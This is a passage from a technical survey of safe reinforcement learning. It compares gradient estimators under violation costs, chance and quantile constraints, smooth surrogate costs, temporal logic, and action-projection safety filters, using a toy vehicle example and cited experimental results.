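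Bias therefore seems to matter most when jumps are strict and the policy encounters them often. Standard locomotion tasks such as Ant and Hopper lack strict jumps, but a 0/1 violation cost has one, and training keeps the policy near it because the best policy is usually at the limit. So IVW-H's success on Ant and Hopper is weak evidence that it would keep a policy within a safety limit.

### Separate weights for reward and cost

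None of these studies combined the estimators separately for a reward and a safety cost, so the case for doing so rests on reasoning. Suppose the vehicle's agent treats the penalised outcome, a − λc(a), as a single function. Its slope is 1 at every sampled speed, so inverse-variance weighting gives the pathwise estimate all the weight. The penalty then has no effect at any λ.

At a mean speed of 0.836, DDCG would detect the jump only when λ exceeds about 0.59, because smooth variation in the reward masks it at lower values. Once the test fails, the agent uses the score-function estimator for the reward as well as the cost, giving up the reward's exact gradient. If the agent tested the reward and cost separately, the reward would pass and the cost would fail at every λ. Separate weights are not enough without such a test, because inverse-variance weighting applied to the cost alone still selects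 the pathwise estimate of 0.

Separate weights do not always reduce noise. When λ is 0.97, combining an exact reward gradient with a score-function cost gradient gives a variance of about 20 per sample. Using the score-function estimator for both, with the outcome at the mean speed as the baseline, reduces the variance to about 14. The errors in the two estimates partly cancel because unusually fast samples raise both the reward and the cost. In tasks with many action dimensions, the score-function estimate of the reward would probably add more noise than this cancellation removes.

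AoBG would also need a different threshold for the cost, one that shrinks as the multiplier λ grows. The update multiplies the cost gradient by λ, so an error of γ in that gradient becomes an error of λγ in the update. At the vehicle's 0.1% limit, where λ is about 30, the same γ would allow an error about 30 times as large as at the 5% limit.

For a pure 0/1 violation cost, the agent can skip these checks because the engineer can set the pathwise weight for the cost to zero from the start and still use the pathwise estimator for the reward. The checks are more useful when the cost has both slopes and jumps, as with a limit on collision force, because the pathwise gradient contains some information about the cost.

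## Limits on the probability of violation and their smooth substitutes

So far, the limit has applied to the average cost. In the vehicle problem, this average equals the probability of a violation because the vehicle makes only one decision. Over a longer episode the two differ, so an engineer has to choose which to limit.

### Total cost, any violation and the worst step

The engineer can limit the probability that an episode contains any violation, instead of limiting the expected total cost. A policy with one violation in every episode has the same average cost as a policy with twenty violations in one episode out of every twenty, but the first is unsafe in every episode and the second in only 5% of them.

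A limit on the worst step applies to the largest cost in an episode, such as the vehicle's top speed. A strict limit must hold whatever happens. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) note in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* that strict worst-case limits tend to be overly conservative and only work with bounded noise. The vehicle's Gaussian noise is unbounded, so none of its policies could meet a strict limit.

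A tight limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of an unsafe episode. If K is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K], so keeping E[K] below 0.05 keeps at least 95% of episodes safe. The reverse is false, since a policy with twenty unsafe steps in every twentieth episode meets a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, although its E[K] is 1. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, show that the best reward under the probability limit is therefore at least as high as under the tight limit on E[K]. If the agent can represent every policy, the gain is at most λδT/(T + 1), where δ is the allowed probability, T + 1 is the number of states in an episode, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a limit on the average share of safe steps.

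### The gradient of the probability of staying safe

Let G be 1 if every state in an episode is safe and 0 otherwise. If the starting state is safe, the probability of staying safe is E[G]. G is an outcome like any other, so the score-function rule for whole episodes gives

∇P(safe) = E[G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)]

with the sum running over all T actions. Chen and colleagues first published this formula in an earlier paper, and they know of no explicit formula before it.

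The formula is unbiased but hard to use. With ordinary rewards, the agent can multiply each action's score by only the rewards that come after it. Here every score is multiplied by the same G, so an episode with a single unsafe step contributes nothing, and a safe episode gives equal credit to all its actions. If each step is safe with probability 99%, independently of the others, 87% of 200-step episodes include an unsafe step and so contribute nothing.

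A baseline helps with part of this. Subtracting 1 from G leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, but only the unsafe episodes contribute to it. For the vehicle at its 5% limit, estimating the gradient to within 10% takes about 7,200 samples with G and 2,000 with G − 1. However, a baseline doesn't show which action caused the violation. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trains language models under a worst-case constraint and has a similar problem. The immediate reward carries no information about the constraint, so all the noise from the penalty ends up in the long-term return.

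Chen and colleagues reduce the noise with a critic. For the action at step t, they replace G with

Cₜ · Q(sₜ, aₜ)

where Cₜ is 1 if the episode has been safe up to step t, and Q is the probability of staying safe from then on. The average is the same if Q is exact. An episode that becomes unsafe at step 150 can now still inform the policy about its first 150 actions. The authors prove that the new weights have a lower variance than the old ones, but they point out that the proof leaves out the scores that multiply them.

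They tested both versions on a point robot that moves past five obstacles in 20 steps. Both reached the target of 95% safe episodes, and the version with the critic converged faster. In a second task, a spacecraft had to land without exceeding a set speed at any point. Averaged over ten training runs, 84.3% of landings were safe with no limit, 89.0% with a limit on the cumulative cost, 93.3% with the basic estimator and 95.3% with the critic. Two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robots, gave these results:

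| Method | Point robot: return | Safe | Car: return | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14.79 | 80.6% | 17.65 | 79.9% |
| Cumulative limit | 5.63 | 89.4% | 7.85 | 89.4% |
| Probability limit | 6.76 | 94.3% | 14.62 | 99.1% |

Some of the improvement in the last row may come from the estimator, though Chen and colleagues credit the kind of limit. The methods in the first two rows use DDPG, which differentiates a learned critic, whereas Chen and colleagues use a score-function formula.

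Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that even the improved gradient was too noisy for long episodes. They instead give credit at each step if the last N + 1 states were all safe. With N = 0 this limits the total number of unsafe steps, and with N = T it limits the probability of violation. A larger N brings the constraint closer to the one the engineer wants but makes the gradient noisier. They describe the result at small N as biased, but it differs mainly because the agent is solving a stricter problem, which more accurate gradients would not fix.

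### Limits on a quantile

Requiring 95% of episodes to cost at most d is the same as requiring the 95% quantile of the cost, q, to be at most d. This restatement changes what the estimators can do. Let F be the cumulative distribution of an episode's cost and f its density. Since F(q) stays at 0.95 as θ changes, differentiating gives f(q)∇q + ∇F(q) = 0, and so

∇q = −∇F(q)/f(q)

Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate ∇F with the score function and drop the unknown density f(q). Because f(q) is positive, dropping it changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and the multiplier can compensate for the change in length.

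Constraining the quantile also makes the pathwise estimator usable. For the vehicle, the 95% quantile of the speed is μ + 1.645σ, and keeping it at or below 1 is equivalent to the original limit. The agent can sort a batch of sampled speeds, take the one at the 95th percentile and differentiate it. The derivative with respect to μ is 1, so the penalty works without smoothing. This works because speed varies continuously. It would not work for a count of collisions, which doesn't change under a tiny change in the actions. In larger problems, the gradient would also be noisy because it comes from one sample in the batch.

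Li and colleagues tested their method on three robot tasks with a limit of 15 on the collision cost per episode. PPO-Lag, which limits the average cost, kept that average near 15, but fewer than 70% of its episodes were within the limit. With a 95% target, the new method kept 93% to 95% of episodes within the limit. It also achieved higher returns than QCPO, an earlier method that approximates the quantile by adding a term to the average cost. On the simplest task, the return was 2.1 with QCPO, 10.3 with the new gradient alone, and 14.2 with the new gradient and a multiplier that falls faster than it rises. On another task, the corresponding returns were 3.5, 5.3 and 12.5, so most of the gain there came from the multiplier.

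### Smoothing the cost moves the optimum

When the cost has no usable slope, pathwise training has to replace it with one that does. A common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. For the vehicle, a sigmoid of width w charges

c̃(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − 1)/w))

With w = 0.05, the smooth substitute is 0.12 at a speed of 0.9, 0.5 at a speed of 1 and 0.88 at a speed of 1.1. If the engineer keeps the limit at 0.05, the best allowed mean speed falls from 0.836 to about 0.78, and the true probability of violation falls from 5% to about 1.4%.

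The shift occurs because the average of c̃ equals the probability that the speed exceeds 1 after adding independent logistic noise with standard deviation πw/√3, or 0.091. Combined with the vehicle's own noise of 0.1, this gives a standard deviation of 0.135. The agent therefore leaves a margin for logistic noise that doesn't affect the actual speed. If it could also learn σ, it would remove its own noise and settle at a speed of 0.853, whereas the true optimum is 1.

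A narrower sigmoid reduces the shift but makes the gradient noisier. The last column gives the number of samples that the pathwise estimator needs to measure the gradient of the average of c̃ to within 10%:

| Width | Best mean | True violations | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.04% | about 80 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.4% | about 230 |
| 0.02 | 0.825 | 4.0% | about 700 |
| 0.01 | 0.833 | 4.7% | about 1,500 |
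| 0.001 | 0.836 | 5.0% | about 16,000 |

The score-function estimator needs about 2,000 samples for the original cost and causes no shift. The pathwise estimator needs more than that at widths below about 0.008, where it also becomes prone to the same empirical bias as on a steep ramp.

The extra caution comes from the sigmoid rather than the pathwise estimator. A score-function agent trained on the same sigmoid would also settle at 0.78, but only the pathwise agent needs the sigmoid to learn anything about the cost.

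An engineer who knows the noise could correct the shift by raising the limit. At a mean of 0.836 the sigmoid's average is about 10.8%, so a limit of 10.8% on the substitute restores the original optimum, but only until σ changes. Peng and colleagues have a better method, which uses the substitute only for the gradient. They multiply smooth safety indicators over all the steps of an episode and differentiate the product through a model of the dynamics. They still update the multiplier λ using the true probability, which *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) estimates as the share of simulated trajectories that stay safe. With a sigmoid of width 0.05, this would return the vehicle's mean to 0.836, with λ at about 0.73 instead of 0.97. In a problem with many parameters, the policy could still meet the limit but earn less than it should,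 because the substitute's gradient may point in a slightly different direction from the true one. Peng's group report learning at least five times as fast as with a popular model-free method.

### When a substitute is too lenient

*A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (Cao and Zavala, 2020) shows that a substitute is never too lenient if it is at least as high as the 0/1 cost everywhere. Its average is then at least the true probability of a violation, so any policy that meets the limit on the substitute also meets the real one. The tightest convex function with this property is a ramp that starts below the speed limit and reaches 1 at the limit. With the best slope, limiting the ramp's average is equivalent to limiting the average of the fastest 5% of speeds, known as the conditional value-at-risk. For the vehicle, this gives a mean of 0.794 and 2.0% violations.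 An exponential curve also satisfies the condition but gives a more cautious policy, with a mean of 0.755 and 0.7% violations.

Cao and Zavala's own substitute is a sigmoid raised enough to satisfy the condition. It can approximate the true limit as closely as desired, but a curve that is too wide may leave no policy that meets the limit, and one that is too narrow makes the problem hard to optimise. They therefore solve a sequence of problems, making the curve sharper each time.

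The ordinary sigmoid doesn't satisfy the condition, since it equals only 0.5 at the speed limit. It overestimated the vehicle's probability of violation because most speeds were below 1, where the sigmoid is too high. If the vehicle can instead drive only at 0.7 or 1.01, and w = 0.05, the sigmoid equals 0.002 and 0.55 at these speeds. The agent can then choose 1.01 about 8.7% of the time and still meet the 0.05 limit on the substitute. Using the excess speed as the substitute is far worse. If the engineer switches to it and leaves the limit at 0.05, the vehicle with normally distributed speeds can raise its mean speed to 1.02 and break the speed limit 57% of the time.

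The direction of the condition also reverses if the constraint is on the probability of staying safe instead of the probability of violation. The smooth indicator that Peng and colleagues use is higher than the true safety indicator everywhere, so its average overstates the probability of staying safe and would be too lenient as a constraint. This does no harm in their method because the multiplier depends on the measured probability.

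### Learning the violation cost

Sometimes nobody can write down the cost, but people can recognise a bad episode. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, train a recurrent neural network on labelled episodes to predict the probability of an unwanted side effect. The network is a smooth substitute that the agent can use with either estimator. The score-function version subtracts the limit from the network's output as a baseline, then multiplies the result by the sum of the scores in the episode. The pathwise version differentiates the output through the network, the policy and a known model of the environment.

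They first compared the two in grid worlds, where side effects depended on single steps and a simpler network was enough. Side effects cost 5 if mild and 10 if severe:

| Task | Estimator | Reward | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | Score-function | −28.29 | 59.00 |
| Pushing a box | Pathwise | −26.80 | 0.30 |
| Driving | Score-function | −28.10 | 5.10 |
| Driving | Pathwise | −25.78 | 2.97 |

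The difference in box pushing is far larger than the spread in the results. In driving, the penalties had standard deviations of about 7, so the evidence there is weak.

Two other tasks had continuous actions and side effects that depended on the whole episode. In one, a robot could spend at most one step in a dirty zone between its start and its goal. In the other, a heating controller could let a server room stay above 21°C for at most one step in a row. At least 95% of episodes had to be free of side effects. The pathwise version almost always met this limit in the robot task, while the score-function version never did. In the heating task, most pathwise runs became safe, but no score-function run converged to a suitable policy. These results were measured using the true definition of a side effect, not the network's output.

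Low and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the scores, which change the probability of every action in an episode even when only a few steps caused the problem. The network's slopes can single out those steps. The pathwise version also benefited from a known model of the environment, and a critic of the kind Chen's group used might have narrowed the gap. However, the pathwise version gives an agent that is certainly unsafe almost no signal to improve, because the network's slope almost vanishes when its output is close to 0 or 1. Low and colleagues therefore recommend regularising the network so that it is less certain, and starting λ above zero so that the policy does not drift into such a region early in training.

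### Smooth temporal logic

Temporal logic lets an engineer state a rule about a whole episode, such as "reach the goal within five seconds and always stay in the safe region". In signal temporal logic, each rule has a robustness score, which is positive if the episode satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't. For "always stay below the speed limit", the score is the smallest margin over all the steps, so the rule limits the worst step. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) explains that a smooth version of the minimum and a differentiable model of the dynamics are enough to carry gradients from the score back to the actions.

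The choice of smooth minimum can change whether an episode counts as safe. Suppose a vehicle drives for 200 steps with a margin mₜ of 0.2 at every step except one, when it exceeds the limit by 0.05. The true minimum is −0.05. Averaging the margins with weights proportional to exp(−10mₜ) gives about 0.19, so the unsafe episode counts as safe, with almost the full margin of 0.2. Another smooth version, −(1/10) log Σₜ exp(−10mₜ), gives −0.34, and would give −0.33 even if every margin were 0.2. It never overstates the minimum, but here it also rejects safe episodes. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) notes that some methods deliberately use approximations that err on the low side, so that a positive score guarantees that the episode satisfies the rule.

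Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, smooth a different logic. A small state machine tracks how much of the rule an episode has satisfied, and normally jumps between states. They replace each true-or-false condition with a sigmoid of its margin, so each state has a probability and the reward becomes differentiable. As written, the sigmoid has a width of one unit, so the smoothing depends on the units of the margin. A robot's torso 5 cm above its minimum height gets a probability of 0.51 if the height is in metres and 0.99 if it is in centimetres. Small errors also build up over time. A condition with a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps has only a 13% chance of holding throughout.

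The paper bounds the difference between the smooth and the original return. Its proof covers only the case in which the machine evaluates every condition incorrectly at once, but an error in a single condition can change whether an episode satisfies the rule. The true difference may therefore exceed the bound.

The experiments used a cart with a pole and three simulated walking robots. The rules combined safety with goals, such as keeping the torso above a critical height while speeding up and then stopping. The experiments compared SHAC and AHAC, which differentiate through short windows of the simulation, with PPO and SAC, which do not differentiate the simulator. On the cart task, SHAC and AHAC reached a return above 0.8 within 20 million steps, while every SAC run and one PPO run had learned almost nothing after 100 million. Across the tasks, smooth rewards led to returns up to twice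 those of the other methods.

Another test used the original rewards to separate the effect of smoothing from that of the algorithms. Without smoothing, SHAC and AHAC did much worse on every task, mostly worse than PPO and SAC, and learned no reasonable policy on two of the walking robots. Smoothing made no difference for PPO and SAC. This fits the vehicle example, in which the pathwise estimator needs a smooth cost and the score-function estimator does not. But the main comparison measured the smoothed return, which only approximates the probability of satisfying the rule. It also had no separate safety limit or multiplier, so a high return does not show how often the robots broke the safety part of their rules.

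## Clipping, projection and safety filters on actions

The methods so far let an agent break the limit during training and then charge it for doing so. A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before the agent executes it. For the vehicle, the simplest filter is a speed governor. The policy proposes a speed *a*, and the vehicle drives at b = min(a, 1). With more action dimensions, a common filter executes the safe action closest to the proposed one, an operation known as projection:

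minimise ½‖b − a‖² over all b in the safe set S(s)

An action belongs to the safe set only if later actions can keep the agent safe. A car five metres from a wall at 100 km/h, for example, has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent a crash. Checking whether an action qualifies requires a model of the system and its disturbances.

The governed vehicle never exceeds 1, so the violation cost is always 0 and the agent needs no multiplier. The average reward becomes E[min(a, 1)]. Its gradient with respect to the mean μ is the probability that the proposed speed is below 1, so training keeps raising the mean, but ever more slowly:

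| Mean proposed speed | Proposals above 1 | Average executed speed | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.836 | 5% | 0.833 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.960 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 98% | 0.999 | 0.02 |

With a filter, the vehicle can earn almost 1, compared with 0.836 for the best allowed policy without one. However, the policy depends on the filter, and without it the vehicle would speed 98% of the time. The filter is also stricter than the original limit, because the vehicle can't use its 5% allowance.

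Adding the filter only after training can also turn the best unrestricted action into a safe action that isn't the best one available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) describes this problem for Q-learning, where the agent learns the value of each action and picks the best. Suppose the vehicle chooses a speed x and a second setting y that should match it, with a reward of −(x − 2)² − 4(y − x)². The best unrestricted choice is (2, 2). Projecting it onto speeds of at most 1 gives (1, 2), with a reward of −5, but the best safe choice is (1, 1), with a reward of −1. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad recommend searching for the best action within the safe set instead.

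### Probability mass at the boundary

When the policy's mean speed before clipping equals the limit of 1, half of the executed speeds are exactly 1, and the rest have an ordinary density below 1. With more action dimensions, projection can map a line or cone of unsafe actions to a single boundary point. The score-function estimator needs the gradient of a log-density, but the executed action has no ordinary density at the boundary.

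An easy mistake is to put the executed speed, b, into the normal distribution's score, (b − μ)/σ². At a mean of 1, the true gradient is 0.5, but this estimate averages −3.5, so the vehicle would slow down. Using the average reward as a baseline changes the average estimate to 0.34, which has the right sign but is still biased. The baseline changes the average because the score computed from the executed speed does not average to zero.

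Gros and colleagues prove that the agent should take the score at the proposed action and the outcome from the executed one:

∇J = E[A(s, b) ∇log π(a | s; θ)]

Here A is the advantage, the expected return after executing b minus the policy's average return from that state. The proof smooths the projection slightly so that it becomes invertible and the executed action has a density, then lets the smoothing shrink to zero. A shorter argument works for the one-step problem. The governor is a fixed function, so the reward min(a, 1) is a function of the proposed speed, and the usual derivation applies. In effect, the filter is part of the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no changes.

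The same question arose earlier for motor commands, which standard code clips to the range a motor accepts. *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chou, Maturana and Scherer, 2017) stated that such bounds introduce a bias when the policy is Gaussian, and proposed a bounded Beta distribution instead. But *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) proved that the usual estimator is unbiased, because it computes the score from the sample before clipping. The estimator is noisier than necessary, however, because all samples beyond a bound have the same outcome but different scores. The paper therefore replaces those scores with their average, which is the gradient of the log-probability of landing beyond the bound.

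For the governed vehicle at a mean of 0.836, every proposal above the limit then gets a score of 20.6 instead of a value from about 16 upwards. At a mean of 1, this change lowers the variance by about 21% with no baseline, but by only 4% with the average reward as the baseline.

Fujita and Maeda tested their estimator on ten simulated control tasks with 50 random seeds each. According to their p-values for million-step runs, it significantly improved learning on seven tasks with PPO and four with TRPO, a related algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. In the text they report three and seven, which does not match those p-values. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the method to a wider class of distributions and gives a stronger guarantee of lower variance.

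### When learning moves the boundary

The correction by Gros and colleagues requires a filter that does not depend on the policy's parameters. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, Gros and Zanon (2019) study a case where the filter does depend on them. Their policy is a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead under safety constraints and executes the first action of the plan. Learning adjusts the controller's model and constraints, so it can move the edge of the safe set. The density of actions may be positive just inside the edge and is zero outside, so the score can be undefined at an edge that moves with θ. The score-function estimator had the same problem with the uniform distribution between 0 and θ.

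The same problem arises for the vehicle if the agent learns the governor's setting *c*, which turns a proposed speed *a* into an executed speed *b* = min(*a*, *c*). Raising *c* slightly raises the executed speed whenever the proposal exceeds *c*, so the gradient of the average executed speed with respect to *c* is the probability that the proposal exceeds *c*. The score-function estimator applied to the proposal gives a gradient of 0, because the density of the proposed speed does not depend on *c*. The pathwise estimator, which missed the boundary's contribution when the cost had a jump, is correct here because min(*a*, *c*) has a slope of 1 in *c* when *a* exceeds *c* and 0 otherwise.

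Gros and Zanon consider several ways to construct a random policy that stays in the safe set and has a usable score:

- The agent can redraw an action until it gets a safe one. The score then includes the gradient of the log-probability of drawing a safe action, which usually requires further sampling. With a predictive controller, checking each draw means solving an optimisation problem.
- The agent can draw actions from a softmax over the controller's planning cost, with a logarithmic barrier that grows without limit at the edge. The score is easy to calculate, but each draw can take many solutions of the planning problem.
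- The agent can add a random disturbance to the planning problem and solve it with a barrier of fixed strength τ. This takes one solution per action and gives a smooth density that fades out at the edge.

They chose the third method. They keep τ finite, at 0.01 in their tests, because as τ approaches zero, probability concentrates at the edge again and the score can degenerate for parameters that move the constraints. The method also needs second derivatives, which take more computation as the number of parameters grows, so it is poorly suited to large neural networks.

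A moving boundary also creates a safety problem, since an update could make the constraints too lenient. For linear controllers, Gros and Zanon restrict each update so that the model's range of disturbances still covers every transition observed so far. In simulations of a stable and an unstable system, performance improved and the state stayed within its limits. With finite data, though, the method can't guarantee safety, because a future disturbance may fall outside the observed range.

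### Lost gradients under projection

To use the pathwise estimator with a fixed filter, the agent differentiates through the projection as well. Gros and colleagues show that this multiplies the policy's gradient by a matrix M. If the active safety constraints are flat,

M = NNᵀ

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along the boundary. Multiplying by M keeps the part of the gradient along the boundary and discards the part perpendicular to it. Suppose a vehicle chooses a speed and a steering angle, with a limit only on the speed, and proposes too high a speed. If the reward's slopes at the executed action are −3 for speed and 2 for steering, the slopes with respect to the proposal are 0 and 2.

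With only one action dimension, clipping can remove the entire gradient. Suppose the vehicle's reward is −(b − 0.7)², where b is the executed speed, so the best speed is 0.7. If a policy without noise proposes 1.2, the governor reduces this to 1, where the reward has a slope of −0.6. The vehicle should slow down, but lowering the proposal to 1.19 still gives an executed speed of 1. The governor's slope is therefore 0, so the gradient is −0.6 × 0 = 0 and the policy never changes. This is the correct derivative, because the reward is the same for every proposal above 1. The zero gradient would do no harm with the original reward, for which 1 is the best safe speed.

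Noise in the proposals restores a small gradient. With σ = 0.1 and a mean of 1.2, about 2.3% of proposals fall below the limit, and the average gradient is −0.012, compared with −1 without the governor. At a mean of 1.3, about 87% of batches of 100 contain no proposal below the limit, so the pathwise estimate is exactly 0. The score-function estimator also depends on these rare proposals, since all the others have the same outcome. In a batch without any, it returns 0 if the baseline equals that outcome and only noise otherwise. A Gaussian policy therefore has trouble leaving the flat region with either estimator. A deterministic policy in that region has no samples below the limit, so its projected gradient is exactly 0.

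### Filters in the policy or the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train with a projection filter. The filter can be part of the environment, in which case the critic has to learn its effect from data, or part of the policy, in which case the algorithm differentiates through it. The paper proves that both give exactly the same updates for score-function algorithms such as A2C, whose critic depends only on the state.

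Whether the filter is in the environment or the policy matters for TD3, which trains a deterministic policy by differentiating a learned critic. If the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic would assign the same value to all proposed actions that lead to the same executed action. An imperfect critic may still have a slope across those proposals, which can move the policy back towards the safe set. If the filter is in the policy, the projection removes that part of the gradient, however accurate the critic is.

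Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 seven times in each setting. TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment than in the policy at controlling a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and navigating past obstacles. On a pendulum, results were similar but slightly better with the filter in the policy. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge on the harder tasks.

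A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. For the governed vehicle with its original linear reward, a penalty of (a − 1)² whenever a exceeds 1 stops the mean at about 1.09 instead of letting it rise indefinitely. The penalty makes the policy less dependent on the filter, but it also changes the objective and slightly lowers the average executed speed, to 0.989.

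When the filter is in the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the part of the gradient that the projection removes. The algorithm can instead add the squared distance between the proposed and projected actions to the policy's loss. This moves unsafe proposals toward the boundary of the safe set but no further, since the distance is zero for safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties from the proposed action and can move the policy into the interior of the safe set. The second critic worked better than the direct loss on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks. The direct loss did better in navigation, where the best actions usually lie on the boundary. On every task, at least one of these two versions matched or beat TD3 with a reward penalty and the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

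### Filters that preserve some of the gradient

TD3 learns the slopes it needs. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied filters for SHAC, which differentiates through short windows of a simulation. Their alternative to projection is a ray mask, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe set. Along a line from the centre, let λ_a be the distance to the proposed action, λ_F the distance to the edge of all possible actions and λ_S the distance to the edge of the safe set. The linear ray mask executes the action at a distance of

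λ_S · λ_a/λ_F

from the centre. If the vehicle's possible speeds run from 0 to 2 and its safe speeds from 0 to 1, the centre is 0.5. A proposal of 2 becomes 1 and a proposal of 1.4 becomes 0.8. The filter has a slope of ⅓ above the centre, so the gradient shrinks but does not vanish. The drawback is that the filter also changes safe proposals, for example reducing 0.8 to 0.6.

A hyperbolic version replaces λ_a/λ_F with tanh(λ_a/λ_S)/tanh(λ_F/λ_S). It changes safe proposals less, mapping 0.8 to 0.77, and keeps unsafe ones close to the boundary. But its slope is only about 0.10 at a proposal of 1.4 and 0.01 at 2, so much of the gradient is lost again. Walter and colleagues also tried regularisation, their term for adding the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the loss.

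The last modification, for the linear ray mask, is a passthrough gradient. The agent still executes the filtered action, but the backward pass treats the filter's slope as 1 in every direction. This is faster and avoids shrinking the gradient. It works when the best action is safe, because the reward's gradient is then zero at that action and training can stop there.

If the best action is unsafe, a passthrough gradient can lead to the wrong point on the boundary. Suppose the safe actions form a rectangle with x between −2 and 2 and y between −1 and 1, and the reward is minus the squared distance from (1, 2). The best safe action is (1, 1), with a reward of −1. Suppose also that the filter pulls unsafe actions straight towards the centre until they reach the edge. It turns an unsafe proposal on the line from the centre through (1, 2) into (0.5, 1), with a reward of −1.25. The reward's gradient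 there is (1, 2), so the passthrough update moves the proposal further out along the same line, and the filter pulls it back to (0.5, 1). Proposals that don't start on this line turn towards it, and the executed action ends at the same point. Differentiating through the filter would instead turn the proposal towards larger x, which moves the executed action along the edge to (1, 1).

The error comes from combining the passthrough gradient with a filter that moves actions towards a centre. With projection instead, the passthrough gradient would reach (1, 1) in this example, because the part of each update parallel to the edge moves the executed action along it. However, the proposed action would keep drifting further outside the safe set, and Gros and colleagues warn that ignoring the projection generally biases the gradient.

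### SHAC, PPO and SAC with filters

Walter and colleagues trained SHAC, PPO and SAC with ten random seeds on three simulated tasks. The first two were balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor. In the third, the agent controlled a battery and a heat pump to keep a home comfortable at low cost. For PPO and SAC, the filter was part of the environment. The table gives the average return, with the number of runs out of ten that got stuck in brackets:

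| Task | Filter | SHAC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | None | −8 (1) | −14 (0) | −596 (0) |
| Pendulum | Projection | −8 (2) | −1,083 (0) | −10 (0) |
| Pendulum | Ray mask | −8 (0) | −424 (0) | −12 (0) |
| Quadrotor | None | −157 (0) | −1,046 (0) | −1,710 (0) |
| Quadrotor | Projection | −333 (0) | −338 (0) | −402 (0) |
| Quadrotor | Ray mask | −251 (0) | −377 (0) | −379 (0) |
| Energy | None | −114,164 (1) | −5,225 (0) | −2,739 (2) |
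| Energy | Projection | −89,167 (0) | −150,179 (0) | −2,293 (3) |
| Energy | Ray mask | −8,793 (0) | −1,843 (0) | −339,006 (0) |

"Stuck" means a run did not converge in the allowed number of steps. The averages leave these runs out, so they overstate how well a method with many stuck runs would do in practice. A run can also converge to a very bad policy, as PPO did on the energy task with the ray mask.

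On the balancing tasks, SHAC had the best average return with every filter, although its lead over SAC on the quadrotor with projection was well within the margin of error. The quadrotor results fit the argument about lost gradients. The best action on that task is mostly safe. SHAC did best without a filter, worse with the ray mask, which shrinks the gradient, and worst with projection, which removes part of it. The pendulum has only one action dimension, so projection removes the whole gradient. Walter and colleagues blame this for the increase in stuck runs, but the increase was only from one run to two, which could easily be chance.

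The ranking reversed on the energy task, where PPO did best both without a filter and with projection, and SAC did best with the ray mask. Walter and colleagues suggest that the task's random disturbances made SHAC's gradients less useful and that SHAC's smooth critic may have fitted the rewards poorly. The ray mask greatly improved SHAC's return but made PPO's much worse. They attribute both changes to smaller gradients, which could have steadied SHAC's training and slowed PPO's, but they did not test this explanation.

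These results do not isolate the effect of the gradient estimator. Only PPO uses the score-function estimator, while SAC differentiates a learned critic. The three algorithms also differ in how they reuse data, and Walter and colleagues tuned all three for training without a filter.

The comparison of filter variants is more controlled, because it uses SHAC throughout:

| Filter | Stuck: pendulum | Stuck: quadrotor | Stuck: energy |
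|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection, regularised | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask, regularised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask, passthrough | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, regularised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With regularisation, projection did as well as training without a filter. One run still got stuck, perhaps because the regularisation was too weak, since stuck runs triggered the filter more often than the others. Walter and colleagues did not try a stronger setting. The regularised hyperbolic mask did best on the quadrotor. The ray mask matched unfiltered training there when it used the passthrough gradient, but that gradient led to the most stuck runs overall. On the energy task, some of the best actions are unsafe, so the passthrough gradient can point in the wrong direction. This explains the stuck runs on the balancing tasks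 less easily, and Walter and colleagues suspect that the larger gradients acted like too high a learning rate on those tasks.

A smooth filter mattered more than leaving safe actions unchanged. Walter and colleagues tested a second way of finding the ray mask's centre, which leaves safe actions unchanged but makes the mapping less smooth. With it, SHAC's return fell from −251 to −432 on the quadrotor and from −8,793 to −79,594 on the energy task. However, the smoother ray mask made SHAC's training on the pendulum take about ten times as long as without a filter, compared with five times for projection.

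## Comparisons in differentiable simulators

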